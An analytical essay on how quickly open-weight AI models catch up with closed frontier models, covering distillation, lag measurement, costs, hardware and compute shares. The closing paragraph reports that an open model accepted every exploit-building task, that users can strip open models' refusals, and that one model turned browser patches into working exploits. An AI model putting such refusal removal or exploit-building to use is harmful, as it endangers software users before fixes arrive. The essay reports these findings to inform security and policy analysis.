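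More troublingly, the three US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. This could spoil a follower's training data without alerting the follower, but any customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies' warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, as a start-up might on the day it launches a product.

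A developer can best protect a model by not selling it. Outsiders cannot distil a model that only its developer uses, so delaying its release by six months sets every follower back by about as long. In the meantime, the developer gives up revenue and ordinary customers use an older model. Cheap distillation gives leading developers a reason to accept the lost revenue, because if rivals can imitate a model within months, its developer has only those months to recoup its cost. Distillation may therefore encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, even though it spreads capabilities once they are on sale.

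## How quickly openly released models catch up

A company that distils a leading model can still keep the result to itself, but once somebody publishes a model of similar ability, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the original developer no longer decides who has the capability. The lag before that happens shows how long a lead lasts. Estimates of the lag for the best open-weight models of 2026 range from about two to eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

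### How to measure a lag

Researchers usually measure an open model's lag by counting the days between the publication of its parameters and the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. If the best open model is L months behind at release and its successor arrives T months later, the average lag over that time is

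$$L+\frac{T}{2}$$

A developer that is two months behind at each release and publishes every six months is therefore five months behind on average. If losing overseas data centres stretched Moonshot's interval to a year, the average lag would rise to eight months, even if each new model were still only two months behind at release, unless other developers released models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

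For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it could plausibly have matched the best closed model. The lag averaged four months. This standard was generous, because an open model counted as a match if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

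The choice of test can matter even more. The table gives different estimates of the lag for one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its release date, 16 June 2026. yaroslavvb calculated the figure for the Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, reports both its own estimate and Z.ai's claim in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The last row applies the stricter rule to Epoch AI's published scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

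| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Up to 2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| All of CAISI's tests | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

Developers can report the tests on which their models do well, and a model may have seen public test questions in training. In spring 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which includes non-public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

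A test also can't show much of a gap if every good model gets nearly full marks. GLM-5.2 scored within 1.5 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on CAISI's three mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would have concluded that the open model had caught up.

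### The newest estimates

By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the other leading open-weight models are also Chinese, including those from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, drew more attention. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. But front-end coding is a small part of what a general-purpose model does. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

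Epoch AI's scores roughly agree with Mowshowitz. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, with a 90 percent interval of 154.7 to 159.7. Closed models had first reached 157.3 144 days before Moonshot published K3's parameters on 27 July. The lower and upper ends of the interval give lags of 228 and 95 days, so even a careful estimate for one model on one index can be off by months.

At the end of July, however, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models with higher ECI scores than Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored about three points higher than the newest models from xAI and Meta, which had come out a week earlier, and also higher than Google's best, although the margins of error overlap. An open model that lags behind "the frontier" can therefore be behind only two companies and ahead of other large developers of closed models.

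The lag is longer for some specialised skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking, near the top of AISI's range of four to seven. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so its figure of four months suggests the gap has widened slightly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that open models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that the time open developers took to match the first closed model of each era halved from one era to the next.

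These results are compatible because they measure different things. Followers may be getting faster at copying each breakthrough, partly through distillation, while the leaders keep improving their models. By the time an open model matches the first closed agent, the closed developers may be selling a much better one. Epoch AI's measure is more useful for judging who holds the strongest capability, since it compares open models with the latest frontier.

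### Consumer hardware and falling prices

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single high-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run open models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on one index, while OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag in everyday use might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

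More recent scores suggest a lag of about a year or more. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, scores 145.0 on the ECI, a level that closed models reached 12 months earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from the same month, is more than 15 months behind. At 4 bits per parameter, each model takes up less than 18 gigabytes, so it fits in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. Two models are too few to show that the lag has grown, particularly as the 2025 estimate used other measures.

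People who rent a model also benefit from falling prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. On average, the price halved at least every seven months, though the drop varied by task.

Prices may fall partly because companies accept smaller profits. *Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, tried to exclude this effect by looking only at open models, which many companies can host, and also adjusted for cheaper hardware. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods alone made models about three times as efficient each year.

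A low price per token doesn't always make a task cheap. Kimi K3 achieved its benchmark scores at its highest effort setting, where it typically uses many more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. CAISI compared the total cost of tasks for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

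### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months says nothing about how far the frontier moved in those months. The gap in ability is roughly

$$\text{gap}=\text{frontier's gain per year}\times\frac{\text{lag in months}}{12}$$

The ECI is suitable for this calculation because it has no ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

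$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50 percent. Fitting the equation to many models and benchmarks at once puts them all on one scale, even when two models have never taken the same test. When models outgrow one benchmark, harder ones take over. The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, since Anthropic's models, for example, do better at coding than their overall scores predict.

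Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. By their fit, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to tasks about 22 times as long, or about 17 percent longer per point.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows how many points a constant four-month lag equals at each pace, and at a hypothetical 28 points a year.

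| Frontier's gain per year | Gap with a four-month lag | Length of task the frontier model can complete, relative to the open model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 2.7 points | 1.5 times |
| 14 points | 4.7 points | 2.1 times |
| 28 points | 9.3 points | 4.2 times |

If the frontier advanced twice as fast, followers would have to halve their lag in months to keep the capability gap from growing. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier open models, noting that "the months are denser now". Automated research could further increase the progress made each month.

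Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, more than the 4.7 in the table. The difference is mostly because the four-month lag uses Epoch AI's generous standard for a match. A stricter standard gives a lag of six months, which the formula converts to 7 points, the lower end of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. A gap of 8 points corresponds to tasks about three and a half times as long, a larger difference than "four months behind" might suggest.

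Raschka's figures suggest that the same thing happened in late 2026. On the index he used, Ergo scored 323, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, 368. Closed models took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's, a rise of about 14 points, and gained about 31 more in the next 93 days. These numbers are rough, because a new model can jump past a level instead of just reaching it, but an open model three months behind in December trailed by more points than one three months behind in September.

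### The machines needed to run open models

Anyone who downloads an openly released model still needs computers to run it. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Holding them takes 18 gaming cards of the kind that can each hold a smaller model. A university or a medium-sized company could afford the hardware for one copy, but running a million copies takes an enormous number of data-centre chips.

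Users can rent those chips. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Customers can also move an open model from one host to another, which makes them more independent than they are with a closed model. But they still compete for the same scarce chips, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them.

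The supply of computing power is very unequal. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China had about 15 percent. If every country put the same fraction of its capacity into running the same open model, the United States could run about five times as many copies as China, and all other countries combined could run about two-thirds as many as China.

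Those shares may have changed, because at 3.3-fold growth a year the world's AI computing capacity has grown about sevenfold since then. They also show where the machines are, and many of the users are elsewhere. The five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the capacity at the end of 2025, but cloud companies with their own models control a lot of the rest.

### Developers that stop publishing and models nobody can buy

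The supply of open models depends on a few companies' willingness to give away something expensive. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI's data list its 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through an API. Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models but has kept some larger ones, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, behind an API. If Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no other open model had scored higher than Ergo, Raschka's lag of 93 days would have been 177. A change in one company's commercial strategy, or an order from its government, could therefore nearly double the lag without any change in technology.

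Closed developers can also make the measured lag shorter by using models internally before releasing them. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, and an open model matches it three months after that, the open model is nine months behind what the company's staff had, but a comparison of public models shows a lag of only three months.

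Moonshot presumably also uses its models internally before publishing them, so its researchers may be closer to Anthropic's than the public figures suggest. Everyone else has to wait for both companies to release their models. If the leading developers stopped releasing their best models, open models would catch up with the best public ones and measured lags would shrink towards zero, even as the real gap grew.

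### Whether a few months matter

For most commercial work, the lag is probably too short to give a closed developer much lasting power. Cloutier and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A company may need a year to reorganise its work around AI, so it loses little by getting the model three months later. Customers can also switch to an open model for anything it does well enough, which limits what a closed developer can charge for that work. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) suggests that other countries' adoption of cheaper open models could undermine the American strategy of leading through frontier models.

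The argument is weaker when someone can use a temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage. Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview for months before an open-weight model came close to it at building exploits, and they used that time to find flaws in their own software. An attacker with the same head start could have gathered secrets or hidden access that would have remained useful long afterwards. A patent obtained during the lead would also still hold after open models caught up, and by then the same few companies may have newer models.

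Rivalry between those companies makes a decisive lead less likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out less than seven weeks apart in spring 2026, and their ECI scores differed by less than a point. Neither company therefore led alone for as long as the two together led open models. The four-to-six-month lag of open models is a better estimate of how long a small group of companies holds a capability than of how long one company does, unless the companies cooperate or one government controls them all.

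A shorter lag also gives defenders less time to prepare, because attackers can download open models too. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits, and it refused none of them. People who run an open model can also remove its refusals. In an October 2026 test on Epoch AI's list, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.
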